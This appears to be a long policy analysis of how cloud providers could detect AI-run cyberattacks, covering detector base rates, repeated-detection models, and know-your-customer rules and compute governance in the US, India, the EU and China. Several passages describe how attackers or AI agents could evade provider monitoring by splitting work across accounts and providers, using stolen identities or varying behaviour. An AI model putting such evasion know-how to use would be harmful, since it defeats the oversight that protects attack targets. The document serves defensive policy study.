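Even an accurate detector would probably produce mostly false warnings, because very few of a cloud provider's new customers are preparing AI-run attacks. People tend to judge a detector by its error rates and forget how rare its targets are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose that customers open 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them serve an AI-run attack. A detector catches 90% of the attackers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 90 of the attackers' accounts and 9,999 of the other 999,900. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, is 90 divided by 10,089, or about 0.9%.

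Catching more attackers barely helps, because a detector that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 1%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the precision to 8.3%, and for half the warnings to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Precision also depends on how many attackers there are, which nobody knows. If there were 10 instead of 100, the original detector's precision would be 0.09%.

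A provider could run a second check on the accounts it has flagged. If this check had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would flag 81 of the 90 attackers' accounts and about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate ones. The precision would rise to about 45%, but the provider would miss nine more attackers.

But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both checks would probably rely on similar evidence. A traveller who pays with a virtual card and connects through a proxy may get a bad automated score, then worry a human reviewer for the same reasons. An attacker with a clean card and a plausible company may pass both checks. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the legitimate customers who failed the first, instead of 1%, about 2,000 of them would still be flagged, and the precision would be only 3.9%.

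| Illustrative case | Attackers flagged | Legitimate customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 1% false-positive rate | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One check, 0.1% false-positive rate | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Two independent checks, 1% each | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two checks that share many mistakes | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

Whether a provider can tolerate low precision depends partly on how many warnings it must examine. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) estimates how many analysts a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day would need. A detector that raises a false alarm on 0.37% of packets, the small units in which data travel, would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts.

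A provider that assesses accounts has far fewer things to examine. At five minutes each, reviewing the 10,089 warnings in the example would take about 840 hours, or a month's work for five people. Checking a customer's explanation probably takes longer than that, but a large provider could handle several times as much work. Suspending all 10,089 accounts, however, would harm thousands of legitimate customers.

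### Error rates in practice

No cloud provider appears to have published error rates for detecting AI-run attacks. The best evidence on detection when infrastructure is acquired comes from domain names. Hao and colleagues report that their system, PREDATOR, caught 70% of malicious domains with a false-positive rate of 0.35%. At those rates, if 100 in every million customers were attackers, about 2% of warnings would be correct.

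*Premadoma* (2019) describes a system for .eu domains that did far better. In live use, 72% of the domains it flagged were malicious, even though its false-positive rate was 2.9%, almost three times the rate in the example. This was possible because malicious registrations were common, and the published figures imply that they made up about 8% of the total. If there were only 100 attackers in a million accounts, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.3%.

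Laboratory tests can mislead in the same way. Erbacher notes that researchers' test data usually contain far too many attacks, and cites one data set that was 40% attacks. He also found that researchers use the term "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of legitimate cases that the detector flags, and others mean the share of alarms that are false. For the detector in the example, the rate would be 1% by the first definition and 99% by the second.

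Companies that sell fraud detection often report accuracy instead. Lin and Wang (2026), in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, claim that a system the payment company Stripe uses to predict free-trial abuse is 90% accurate. Accuracy normally means the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. In the example, a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate, so we can infer little from Stripe's figure about how many honest customers the system blocks.

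Lin and Wang also report that Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months, and estimate that this saved $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 per trial. Because this abuse is so common, Stripe has many cases to learn from, whereas cloud providers don't have many cases of AI-run attacks.

The closest published test at a cloud provider comes from Microsoft. In *Early Detection of Fraud Storms in the Cloud* (2015), Neuvirth, Finkelstein and colleagues tried to detect sudden waves of fraudulent accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These waves begin when fraudsters find a weakness in the sign-up process and exploit it in large numbers. The researchers used hourly counts of new subscriptions and of processor cores in use from January to September 2014.

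Neuvirth and colleagues first trained a system on past examples of fraud, but it detected none of the waves, which were rare and looked very different from Azure's usual activity. A system that predicted normal use and looked for large departures from it worked better. They considered its false-positive rate low if each combination of region and subscription type had false alerts on fewer than 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. After Microsoft put the system into use, some alerts turned out to have harmless causes, such as a change to the default region.

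Microsoft's system monitored whole data centres because account-level data took too long to collect. It could detect many fraudulent accounts at once, but an attacker with two GPU servers would change a data centre's total too little to be noticed. Microsoft also had to wait about a month for final confirmation of which accounts were fraudulent, for example from reports of stolen cards. A provider may never get such confirmation for an AI-run attack, so it would struggle to measure how many attacks it missed.

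Providers can choose whether to reduce false alarms or missed detections. *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (2018) describes a system designed to wrongly flag as few accounts as possible, even if it misses more suspicious ones. That is a sensible choice for a business with up to billions of users, but it makes attackers who look only slightly unusual more likely to go undetected.

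### Spreading an attack over many accounts

An attacker can make each account look less unusual by dividing the work among several, but the provider may still flag one of them. Suppose an operation uses 20 accounts, each with an independent 5% chance of being flagged. The chance that the provider flags none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance that it flags at least one.

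On average, the provider would flag only one of the attacker's 20 accounts, among thousands of false warnings. If an employee recognised that account as malicious and suspended it, the attacker would lose a twentieth of the operation. To find the other 19, the provider would have to link the accounts through details they share.

If the 20 accounts are spread evenly over four providers, each provider has only a 23% chance of flagging at least one of its five. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect future attackers to split their operations this way across models, cloud companies and tools, so that no single firm sees enough to recognise the attack.

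Attackers can also buy accounts that have little in common. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who used a site for small online jobs to pay people about $252 in total to create 2,290 YouTube accounts and hand them over. Methods for finding fake accounts usually depend on one person having created them all, so they would probably fail here. Cloud accounts with working payment cards would cost much more, but 20 of them might still be affordable.

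However, the accounts may not be independent. If an attacker sets them all up the same way, a detector may flag nearly all of them or none, which makes a warning less likely but much more useful. Varying the accounts makes them harder to link but gives the provider more independent chances to flag one.

### Lohn's model of repeated detection

Weak detection can still be effective if an attacker has to get past it many times. Lohn models this mathematically in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), and Mittelsteadt and colleagues rely on his results to argue for many layers of detection. Lohn considers what happens if AI enables huge numbers of attacks that differ from one another, unlike the identical copies of an ordinary computer worm.

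In his simplest case, a target has n defences, each of which fails with probability p. An attack has to get past all of them, so it succeeds with probability pⁿ. The chance L that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Each added defence multiplies an attack's chance of success by p, so the number of attacks needed to keep the same chance of a breach grows exponentially with the number of defences.

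Lohn then considers attackers who learn. Once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker. If defenders detect the attacker, they repair everything, and the attacker has to start again. Breaking one defence takes an average of (1 − p)/p failed attempts, so breaking all of them takes k = n(1 − p)/p. If each attempt escapes detection with probability u, the chance that at least one of A attackers gets through undetected is:

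L = 1 − (1 − uᵏ)ᴬ

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, which makes k 285. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is just under 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% reduces that chance to about one in 100 million.

These numbers are too favourable to defenders, because the equation assumes every attacker fails the average number of times. Some attackers would be lucky and fail far fewer times, and they are the most likely to succeed. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the defence and about a 5% chance of being detected, so an attacker has a roughly even chance of breaking the defence before being detected. The chance of doing this 15 times in a row is about 1 in 22,000, so among 100,000 attackers we would expect four or five to get through.

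Allowing for luck in this way, the chance of at least one breach is about 99% at a 5% detection rate and 1% at a 10% rate. Lohn's main conclusion still holds, because a modest gain in detection greatly reduces the chance of a breach. But his example defences would be far from adequate at the 5% rate.

Detecting attackers as they acquire computing brings much less of this benefit. An attacker with 20 accounts faces 20 chances of detection instead of hundreds. Doubling the detection rate from 5% to 10% would reduce the chance of escaping all of them from 36% to 12%, which is useful but a far smaller fall than in Lohn's example. The attacker also loses less when detected. In Lohn's model, a detected attacker loses all progress, whereas someone who loses one cloud account keeps the other 19 and can open a replacement elsewhere.

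The equations also leave out false alarms, so better detection has no downside in the model. But a provider would often have to flag more customers to catch more attackers. If doubling the detection rate also doubled the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the provider in the earlier example would have about 20,000 false warnings. Lohn suggests that AI could help defenders investigate more alerts and so set stricter thresholds. This could help providers too, although an AI reviewer would have the same limited evidence about a new customer.

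Adding more checks also helps less when they tend to fail together. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) includes a dependence factor to account for this. If an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each of three independent checks, the attacker passes all three 12.5% of the time. With a dependence factor of 1.5, applied once for each check after the first, the figure rises to 28%.

The model fits better where attackers have to keep acquiring infrastructure. *INFERMAL* notes that criminals need a constant supply of single-use domain names, because defenders block each one once it appears on a blacklist. Recorded Future, which tracks attackers' servers, found in its *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* that command-and-control servers lasted an average of 54.8 days. At that rate, an attacker who kept ten running for a year would need about 67 in total. If each had a 5% chance of being detected,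 there would be a 97% chance of detecting at least one. Small or short operations would give defenders far fewer opportunities to detect them.

### Can agents hide their need for computing?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to vary their behaviour so much that an agent may never do anything unusual enough to cross a detection threshold, or repeat a behaviour often enough for defenders to learn from it. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge early research suggesting that agents leave some detectable signatures.

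One reply is that an agent can change its methods much more easily than its need for computing. Neuvirth and colleagues similarly argue that fraudsters can quickly change how they break in, but usually change what resources they use only when their purpose changes. The researchers therefore expect detectors based on resource use to remain effective for longer.

This is partly right for model computing. A model that needs 1,000 GB of GPU memory will need it however cleverly the agent behaves. The attacker can still choose a smaller model, use one hosted by someone else, or run copies at different providers, but each choice has a drawback or a risk.

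Legitimate customers need GPUs too. Suppose 1% of legitimate new customers order at least 16 GPUs. A provider that flags every such order has a false-positive rate of 1%, so even if it catches all 100 attackers in the example, its precision is only 1%. Checking for a need that attackers can't easily hide helps a provider miss fewer of them, but it doesn't reduce the number of false warnings unless legitimate customers rarely have the same need.

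Fraudsters on Azure were easier to distinguish because genuine customers used as few cores as they could, while the fraudsters in one wave took as many as possible, as cryptocurrency miners do on stolen accounts. An attacker who pays for GPUs has the same reason to economise as a start-up, and operational infrastructure is even less distinctive.

### How early would a warning come?

A correct warning also has to arrive before the attack. Sophisticated hacking groups, many of them linked to states, have the longest gaps between acquiring infrastructure and being exposed. *From Concealment to Exposure*, by Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues, used 2,188 public reports and historical internet records to study the infrastructure of 405 such groups over more than a decade. The groups connected their domains to servers an average of 317 days (median 187) before anyone publicly reported the attack.

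Defenders would usually have less time than this, because the count runs until a security company publishes its report, which may be long after the attack. By publication, 73.6% of the internet addresses no longer served the attackers' domains, and the median address had last been used 75 days earlier. Some groups leave domains unused for months to make them look established, which gives defenders more time but little suspicious activity to find.

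Ordinary crime leaves much less time to warn targets. Avgetidis and colleagues cite detection times of 21 hours for phishing and 11 days for malware that steals passwords. A provider that spent a few days reviewing a suspicious account could still warn the targets of a slow espionage campaign, but would be too late for most phishing. If AI agents cut the preparation time of state-linked groups to a tenth, the median time to the public report would fall from 187 days to about 19.

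Security companies report that they find malicious infrastructure earlier than other sources do by looking for it directly. Recorded Future's *2022 Adversary Infrastructure Report* gives an average of 33 days between its scans finding a command-and-control server and other sources reporting it. Unit 42 says that its system for checking domains at registration finds malicious ones an average of 9.25 days earlier than a well-known public scanner. Both companies sell such detection, and their figures measure their lead over other detectors rather than over attackers. If a server starts attacking on its second day and another source reports it a month later, finding it on the third day counts as a long lead but doesn't prevent the attack.

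A provider could also use warnings to follow trends without knowing which ones are right. Recorded Future (2024) suggests that the rate at which attackers create servers may give some insight into future activity. Similarly, if a provider's monthly warnings rose from 10,000 to 12,000 with no change in its customers or its detector, it would have reason to suspect a new campaign. An operation with 20 accounts would be far too small to detect this way.

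## What do know-your-customer rules require of cloud providers?

American cloud providers have no general duty to establish who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty in January 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal would mainly help investigators find out, after an attack, who had rented a server. It also describes monitoring that could reveal an attack earlier, but would not require it.

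### Sign-up without a rule

In 2021 the department asked the industry how providers identified their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), summarises the answers. Providers collected no uniform set of data, but they normally required an email address and a payment method.

A working payment card is some evidence of identity, because the bank that issued it has usually done its own KYC check on the cardholder. But the provider learns only that the customer can use the card, not that the customer is the cardholder. Prepaid cards and cryptocurrency are even weaker evidence. Business customers may also have to give company details, but an attacker who wants a few cheap servers can sign up as an individual.

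### From foreign hackers to AI training

The US proposal grew out of two executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. Donald Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. It required the Commerce Department to write rules to deter foreign hackers from using American servers. Hackers could rent a server, attack from it and move to another before investigators had obtained any records. Some rented through foreign resellers, which might not record who their customers were.

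The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an early request for comments on how to carry out the order, drew 21 responses. In October 2023, before the department had proposed a rule, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 added two requirements for providers. They would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that foreign resellers checked identities. Commerce covered both orders in its proposal of 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April.

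The first order concerns infrastructure used in cyber operations, and the second concerns the training of models that might later assist attackers. Neither was written for the case of an AI agent running an existing model on rented chips.

### What a provider would have to do

Each provider would need a written customer identification program that sets out how it collects customers' details, verifies the identity of foreign customers and stores the records. Providers could tailor their programs to their size, products and risks, as long as they met minimum requirements.

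The provider would first have to work out whether the customer was foreign. Under the proposal, US citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and anyone located in the United States count as American, and everyone else counts as foreign. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25%. An American company with even one foreign beneficial owner would therefore need checking.

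From a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain at least:

- a name and address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access

This is less than an American bank must collect, because it includes neither a date of birth nor an identification number. Commerce left out national identification numbers after commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

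The provider would then verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. It would normally do this before opening the account, but the program could let a customer start with limited permissions or closer monitoring while the check continued. The provider would also have to set rules in the program for when to refuse or close an account after a failed check, and for how a legitimate customer could correct a mistake.

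Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and periodically check that the information was accurate. A sudden change in the recorded internet addresses might show that somebody else had taken over the account, but the proposal does not require providers to look for such changes automatically. The stated purpose of the records is to help law enforcement.

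Commerce would oversee compliance through annual certifications. Providers would describe how they verified identities and detected malicious activity, list their foreign resellers, and report the number of foreign customers they could not verify. The department could also require a provider to submit a copy of its program within ten days, assess its compliance, or request an audit.

### Which purchases the proposal would cover

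An attacker can get computing in several ways, and the proposal treats them very differently. The table applies the proposal's definitions to the main ways. The entries on hosted models and stolen accounts are inferences from those definitions.

| What the attacker obtains | Would the proposal require an identity check? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| GPU servers or a virtual private server from an American provider | Yes, if the customer is foreign | The definition covers rented processing on shared or whole machines |
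| A free trial | Yes, if the customer is foreign | The definition includes trial offers |
| A proxy service | Yes, if the customer is foreign | Commerce counts proxies as infrastructure services |
| A server bought through a foreign reseller | Yes, by the reseller | The American provider would have to make sure of it |
| A server from an American provider's foreign subsidiary | Not directly | Commerce does not count the subsidiary as an American provider |
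| A domain name | No | A registrar does not supply computing |
| Access to a model that another company hosts | Probably not | The customer can't install and run software of its choice |
| A stolen cloud account | No new check when the thief takes over | The owner has already passed |

The proposal would cover GPU clouds and much of the operational infrastructure that attackers use, including the cheap virtual private servers that need no special request. But it would do little about the thefts and exposed accounts that AI agents have used so far, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

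A foreign attacker could also try to avoid verification by posing as an American. Providers would not have to follow the full procedure for American customers, but would need to take reasonable care to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be one. An attacker who passed this first check with a stolen American identity would avoid the rest of the rule, including the minimum list of records.

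An AI agent could not be the customer, because the proposal defines a customer as an individual or an entity, such as a company, that contracts with the provider. If an agent rented a server for its operator, the provider would verify the operator's identity. If a company's agent exceeded its permissions, the provider would then know whom to contact. The check would be less useful against an agent using a stolen identity, and passing it would not show whether a person or an agent was using the account. Agent identifiers, which are credentials that name an agent and whoever is responsible for it, are a separate proposal.

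### Resellers and AI training reports

A provider that sells through resellers may never deal with the people using its servers. Under the proposal, American resellers would count as providers, though they could adopt the identification program of the company whose services they sold. A provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had a program that met the same standards. If the provider knew that the reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

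That would remove an easy way to hide, but the provider would still rely on a company abroad to check documents properly. Commerce could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat this as confidential business information.

Apart from checking identities, a provider would have to tell Commerce within 15 days about any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer, the estimated number of calculations, the expected training dates, the type of chip, and how the customer would protect the finished model from theft. "Knowledge" of such a transaction would include awareness that the training was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring the evidence.

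Commerce left the technical definition of a reportable model to later rules. Under any definition, an attacker who downloaded an open-weight model would not trigger a report, because the model would already be trained. The 16 H100s in the earlier example would be running inference, so the provider would have to check the customer's identity but not tell Commerce what the chips were for.

### Monitoring in place of identity checks

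The part of the proposal most relevant to early warning would let a provider ask Commerce for an exemption from the identification program if the provider ran an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. This program would have to detect, prevent and reduce malicious activity by looking for red flags, which are patterns or events that suggest a customer may be preparing or carrying out an attack.

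Red flags could come from suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, or warnings from victims and the police. The provider would choose how to respond, and could monitor the account, contact the customer, require a trusted payment method, suspend the account, notify law enforcement or decide that no action was needed. It would have to update the red flags as attackers changed their methods. A senior manager or the board would have to approve the program.

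When deciding on exemptions, Commerce would also consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and joined a consortium that shares data while protecting privacy. Such sharing could help detect attackers who split their accounts among several companies. The department could revoke an exemption at any time, and exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

A provider that only checks identities might approve every account that an attacker opens with a different stolen identity. A provider with a deterrence program could also compare the accounts and watch their traffic, so the exemption could do more to detect attacks than the rule it replaces. But an exempt provider would not need to keep the same identity records, which might leave investigators with less information after an attack.

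Under the proposal, Commerce would judge whether a provider's program was "sufficiently robust", but there is no set false-positive rate or number of attacks the program must catch. That flexibility makes sense when nobody has reliable data on AI-run attacks, but a provider could satisfy Commerce with a well-documented program that rarely caught anyone.

### Special measures and penalties

Besides the checks on individual customers, the Commerce secretary could impose two special measures. The first would ban accounts in a foreign country, or place conditions on them, if the secretary found that many people there were obtaining or reselling American cloud services for cyberattacks. The second would apply the same restrictions to a particular foreign person or company.

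The secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the effect on legitimate business and on American providers' ability to compete. Each measure would last up to a year unless the government renewed it. The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would start. Its introduction gives 30 days after publication, but the text of the rule would give providers 180 days before they had to act.

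Even 30 days is slow when an attacker can replace a server in minutes. A special measure might work against a reseller that kept serving criminals, because a business with customers and a reputation is harder to replace. It would be much less useful against an attacker who could reappear with a stolen identity from another country.

Providers that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Violations include failing to maintain an identification program and making false statements to the Commerce Department. The penalties would be for failures of procedure, so a provider that followed its program carefully would not break these requirements merely because an attacker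 deceived it.

### What is in force

Of the two executive orders, only Executive Order 13984 remains in force. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A presidential notice of 24 March 2026 in the Federal Register records that revocation but lists Executive Order 13984 without marking it as revoked. The notice also extends for another year the national emergency on which Executive Order 13984 depends.

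Commerce therefore still has a presidential instruction to write identity rules for foreign cloud customers, but the order behind the AI training reports is no longer in force. That order also contained the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers check identities. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the 2024 proposal as not finalised. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, but there is no sign of a final rule since then. If Commerce finishes the rule, it will probably have to drop or rework the parts on AI training.

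KYC duties have also entered American law through export controls on AI chips. Under a final rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department reviews applications to export NVIDIA's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. The department previously presumed that it would refuse these applications.

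One condition covers remote access, since a company that can't buy the chips might rent them from one that can. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out prohibited users and send it to Commerce. It must also list any intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a parent company headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The buyer must limit its cloud customers' use of the chips for both training and inference.

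Because this rule covers inference, it is more relevant to AI-run attacks than the 2024 training reports were. But it applies only to chips exported under these licences, and it is meant mainly to exclude military users and parties already under US restrictions. It does not cover an unknown criminal who rents H100s from an American GPU cloud, or a Chinese attacker who rents them in Europe from a company that needed no such licence.

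According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), an American law firm, another chip rule, which Commerce published in January 2025, included a KYC form for vetting customers in the chip-making industry. The form is meant for companies that manufacture and package chips, rather than for those that rent out servers.

How well export rules control cloud access also depends on whether the government enforces them. The AI Diffusion Rule, another measure from January 2025, aimed partly to limit China's access to AI computing through data centres elsewhere. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, as Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, explains. The AI Diffusion Rule was still legally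 in effect then, although Commerce was not enforcing it.

### Rules in other countries

India went further than the United States in April 2022. Its national cybersecurity agency ordered data centres, cloud companies, and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs) to keep validated customer names, addresses and contact numbers. Providers must also record why each customer wants the service and which internet addresses they assigned, and keep all these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order covers both domestic and foreign customers, so an attacker can't avoid these requirements by posing as an Indian customer.

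A customer's stated purpose could help a provider judge whether their later behaviour makes sense. A customer who rents a server for an online shop should have little reason to scan a ministry's network. But an attacker can state a purpose that would explain the scanning, such as security research.

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 imposes security duties on cloud providers but does not require them to identify every customer. It does require domain name registries and registrars to collect each domain holder's name, email address and telephone number, and to have procedures for verifying them. Registries and registrars must also answer lawful requests for the data within 72 hours.

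This is almost the reverse of the American proposal, which covers servers but not domains. If both systems were in force, an attacker with a European domain and an American server would face a check on each.

China has required real-name registration for network access and domain names since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. None of these rules was designed to detect AI agents. They can supply a name to investigate, but a cloud provider still needs a reason to suspect the account.

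### Objections and replies

Even some groups that shared the American proposal's aim opposed it. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, agreed that foreign attackers should not exploit American cloud services but argued that the proposed solutions would be ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" and expected the proposal to harm companies, users' privacy and ultimately American security.

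Cost was the most common concern among those who responded to the Commerce Department in 2021. Commerce accepted that some providers would face new costs, and estimated the total at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

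The low estimate is hard to believe. It averages less than $11,000 per provider, yet Commerce also estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer and record the result. At that speed, one employee working 2,000 hours a year could process 6,000 customers. A large provider with many more new foreign customers than that would have to automate most of the work or hire many people.

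Commerce responded by proposing to let providers match their checks to the risk. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 new accounts, spending 20 minutes checking each one would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for 167 people. Checking only the 10,089 accounts that the detector flagged would take about 3,400 hours. But the proposal would still require some verification of every foreign customer, so risk-based checks would save less time than this example suggests.

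The department refused to exempt small companies altogether, because attackers could then use them to avoid the checks. That reasoning is sound, but small providers have fewer customers to share the cost of a compliance system. Letting resellers adopt a larger company's program would help some small providers.

Commenters wanted any rule to be consistent with Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law. Commerce replied that the information it wanted was either not protected or covered by exemptions. It also proposed to let only employees who needed the records see them, and to require safeguards such as encryption.

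These safeguards would limit casual access, but they wouldn't remove the main risk. Providers would hold more identity data for longer, and a breach could expose people who had only rented a server. Journalists and dissidents under repressive governments may have good reasons to withhold their names from providers. The proposal offers them no obvious alternative, though a provider with an exemption might be able to offer one.

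Other commenters feared that foreign customers would leave for providers outside the United States. They objected to the special measures in particular, because customers might not want to depend on a service that the US government could cut off. Commerce answered that the secretary would have to consider harm to American providers before imposing a measure. This doesn't fully address the concern, since the ordinary identity checks would apply to foreign customers from the start. There is some support for the concern from India, where several large VPN companies moved their servers out of the country rather than keep the customer records a government order required. However, VPN customers probably care more about anonymity than most people who rent servers.

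Perhaps the most serious objection is that skilled attackers would give false identities. Some commenters told Commerce in 2021 that this would make any such rule ineffective. The proposal is meant to make deception harder by allowing providers to combine documents with other evidence, and by requiring more information about companies whose identity is in doubt.

Identity checks are arguably worthwhile even if they often fail. A false identity costs money, takes time to get and can leave evidence. An attacker who keeps needing new servers may reuse a document, card or phone number, which would help investigators link the accounts. But stronger checks would also turn away more honest customers, who far outnumber attackers.

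### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have applied KYC for decades, and most of their alerts lead to no visible result. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports with the authorities, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate applied to all the reports, about one in every 625 alerts led to an inquiry.

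The institute wanted to show that the system was inefficient, and the figures may understate its value. Investigators can search banks' reports without contacting the bank, and a report that seems useless at first may help solve a case years later. Still, a cloud provider would have less direct evidence than a bank and would be looking for a much rarer crime, so it should not expect its warnings to be more precise.

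Compliance is relatively more expensive for small companies. In a 2020 study of 11 American banks, GAO found that the direct cost of complying with the anti-money-laundering rules was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Verifying customers and reporting suspicious activity were among the most expensive tasks. A small GPU cloud would probably face a similar disadvantage when competing with Amazon or Microsoft.

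The effect of identity rules also depends on whether firms follow them. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, and wrote to thousands of firms that create companies for clients. International standards required these firms to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. An attacker could open a cloud account in the name of a company formed this way, and a provider that checked only the company's registration would find it genuine.

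## Can compute governance built for large AI models catch cyber operations?

Compute governance means using control over computing power to oversee AI. Researchers designed most of its tools for companies that train the largest models. An AI-run attack only has to run a model, so these tools would miss nearly all such attacks unless governments adapted them.

Computing is easier to control than the data and algorithms AI also needs, which people can copy over the internet. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing hardware is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large data centre is detectable because it takes up land and draws a lot of electricity. Its owner can refuse a customer or cut one off, and can count the chips and the hours each customer uses. Only a few companies make and operate the most advanced chips, so a government has few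 firms to deal with.

Small amounts of computing are much harder to detect than large ones. Two servers in a data centre with 30,000 GPUs are easy to overlook, even though nobody can hide the data centre itself.

### Checking the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud providers investigate customers who use very large amounts of computing. Export controls prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on such rentals, preferring that large customers be monitored and that only those on the Entity List, a US list of organisations subject to trade restrictions, be restricted. Monitoring would also give the government early notice of dangerous new models.

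The scheme would apply to customers whose total number of calculations exceeds a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the number used to train GPT-4, citing an estimated training cost of $50 million. Providers already record chip hours for billing and can convert them into calculations. Providers would watch for customers reaching 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any who crossed it without passing the check.

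A customer above the threshold would have to give proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a tax number. Its key staff and beneficial owners would provide their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. The customer would also have to explain what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. This is more information than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require, but from far fewer customers.

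Egan and Heim list several red flags:

- money from an unclear source
- internet addresses in a country of concern, or large flows of data to or from one
- a request for far more computing than the leading models need
- use that doesn't match the stated purpose, such as training by a customer who claimed only to run a model

Unclear funding or a revealing internet address might expose a careless attacker. The other signs are less useful because an attacker needs a fairly ordinary amount of computing and can truthfully say it is for running a model.

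Customers might split a project among several providers to stay below the threshold, much as bank customers have split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to prevent this. American competition law may restrict such sharing, so they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. This method could find an attacker who uses the same company name at four providers, but not one who uses a different stolen identity at each.

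Egan and Heim do not claim that their scheme would cover every dangerous use of AI. They acknowledge that smaller models can already help with targeted cyberattacks, but argue that a threshold low enough to cover all models would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They leave oversight of inference to later work.

In a footnote, they also consider an AI agent that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more computing power. They argue that checks should ensure that whoever obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity. But an agent that rented a few servers at a time would never reach a threshold based on GPT-4. Their suggestion of light identity checks for all customers, with full investigations only above the threshold, would be more useful against such an agent. Identity records and checks on resellers can help investigators trace an attack of any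 size.

### What a provider could do

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers in overseeing AI. The last column of the table is an inference about how each role would apply to an AI-run attack.

| Role | Use in overseeing large models | Use against an AI-run attack |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protecting a developer's model files from theft | Keeping attackers from obtaining closed models |
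| Record keeping | Showing who used how much computing | Tracing a server to an account afterwards |
| Verification | Checking who the customer is, what type of work they run and how much computing it uses | Checking identity, since the type and amount of work rarely reveal an attack |
| Enforcement | Cutting off a developer that breaks the rules | Suspending an account that the provider has reason to suspect |

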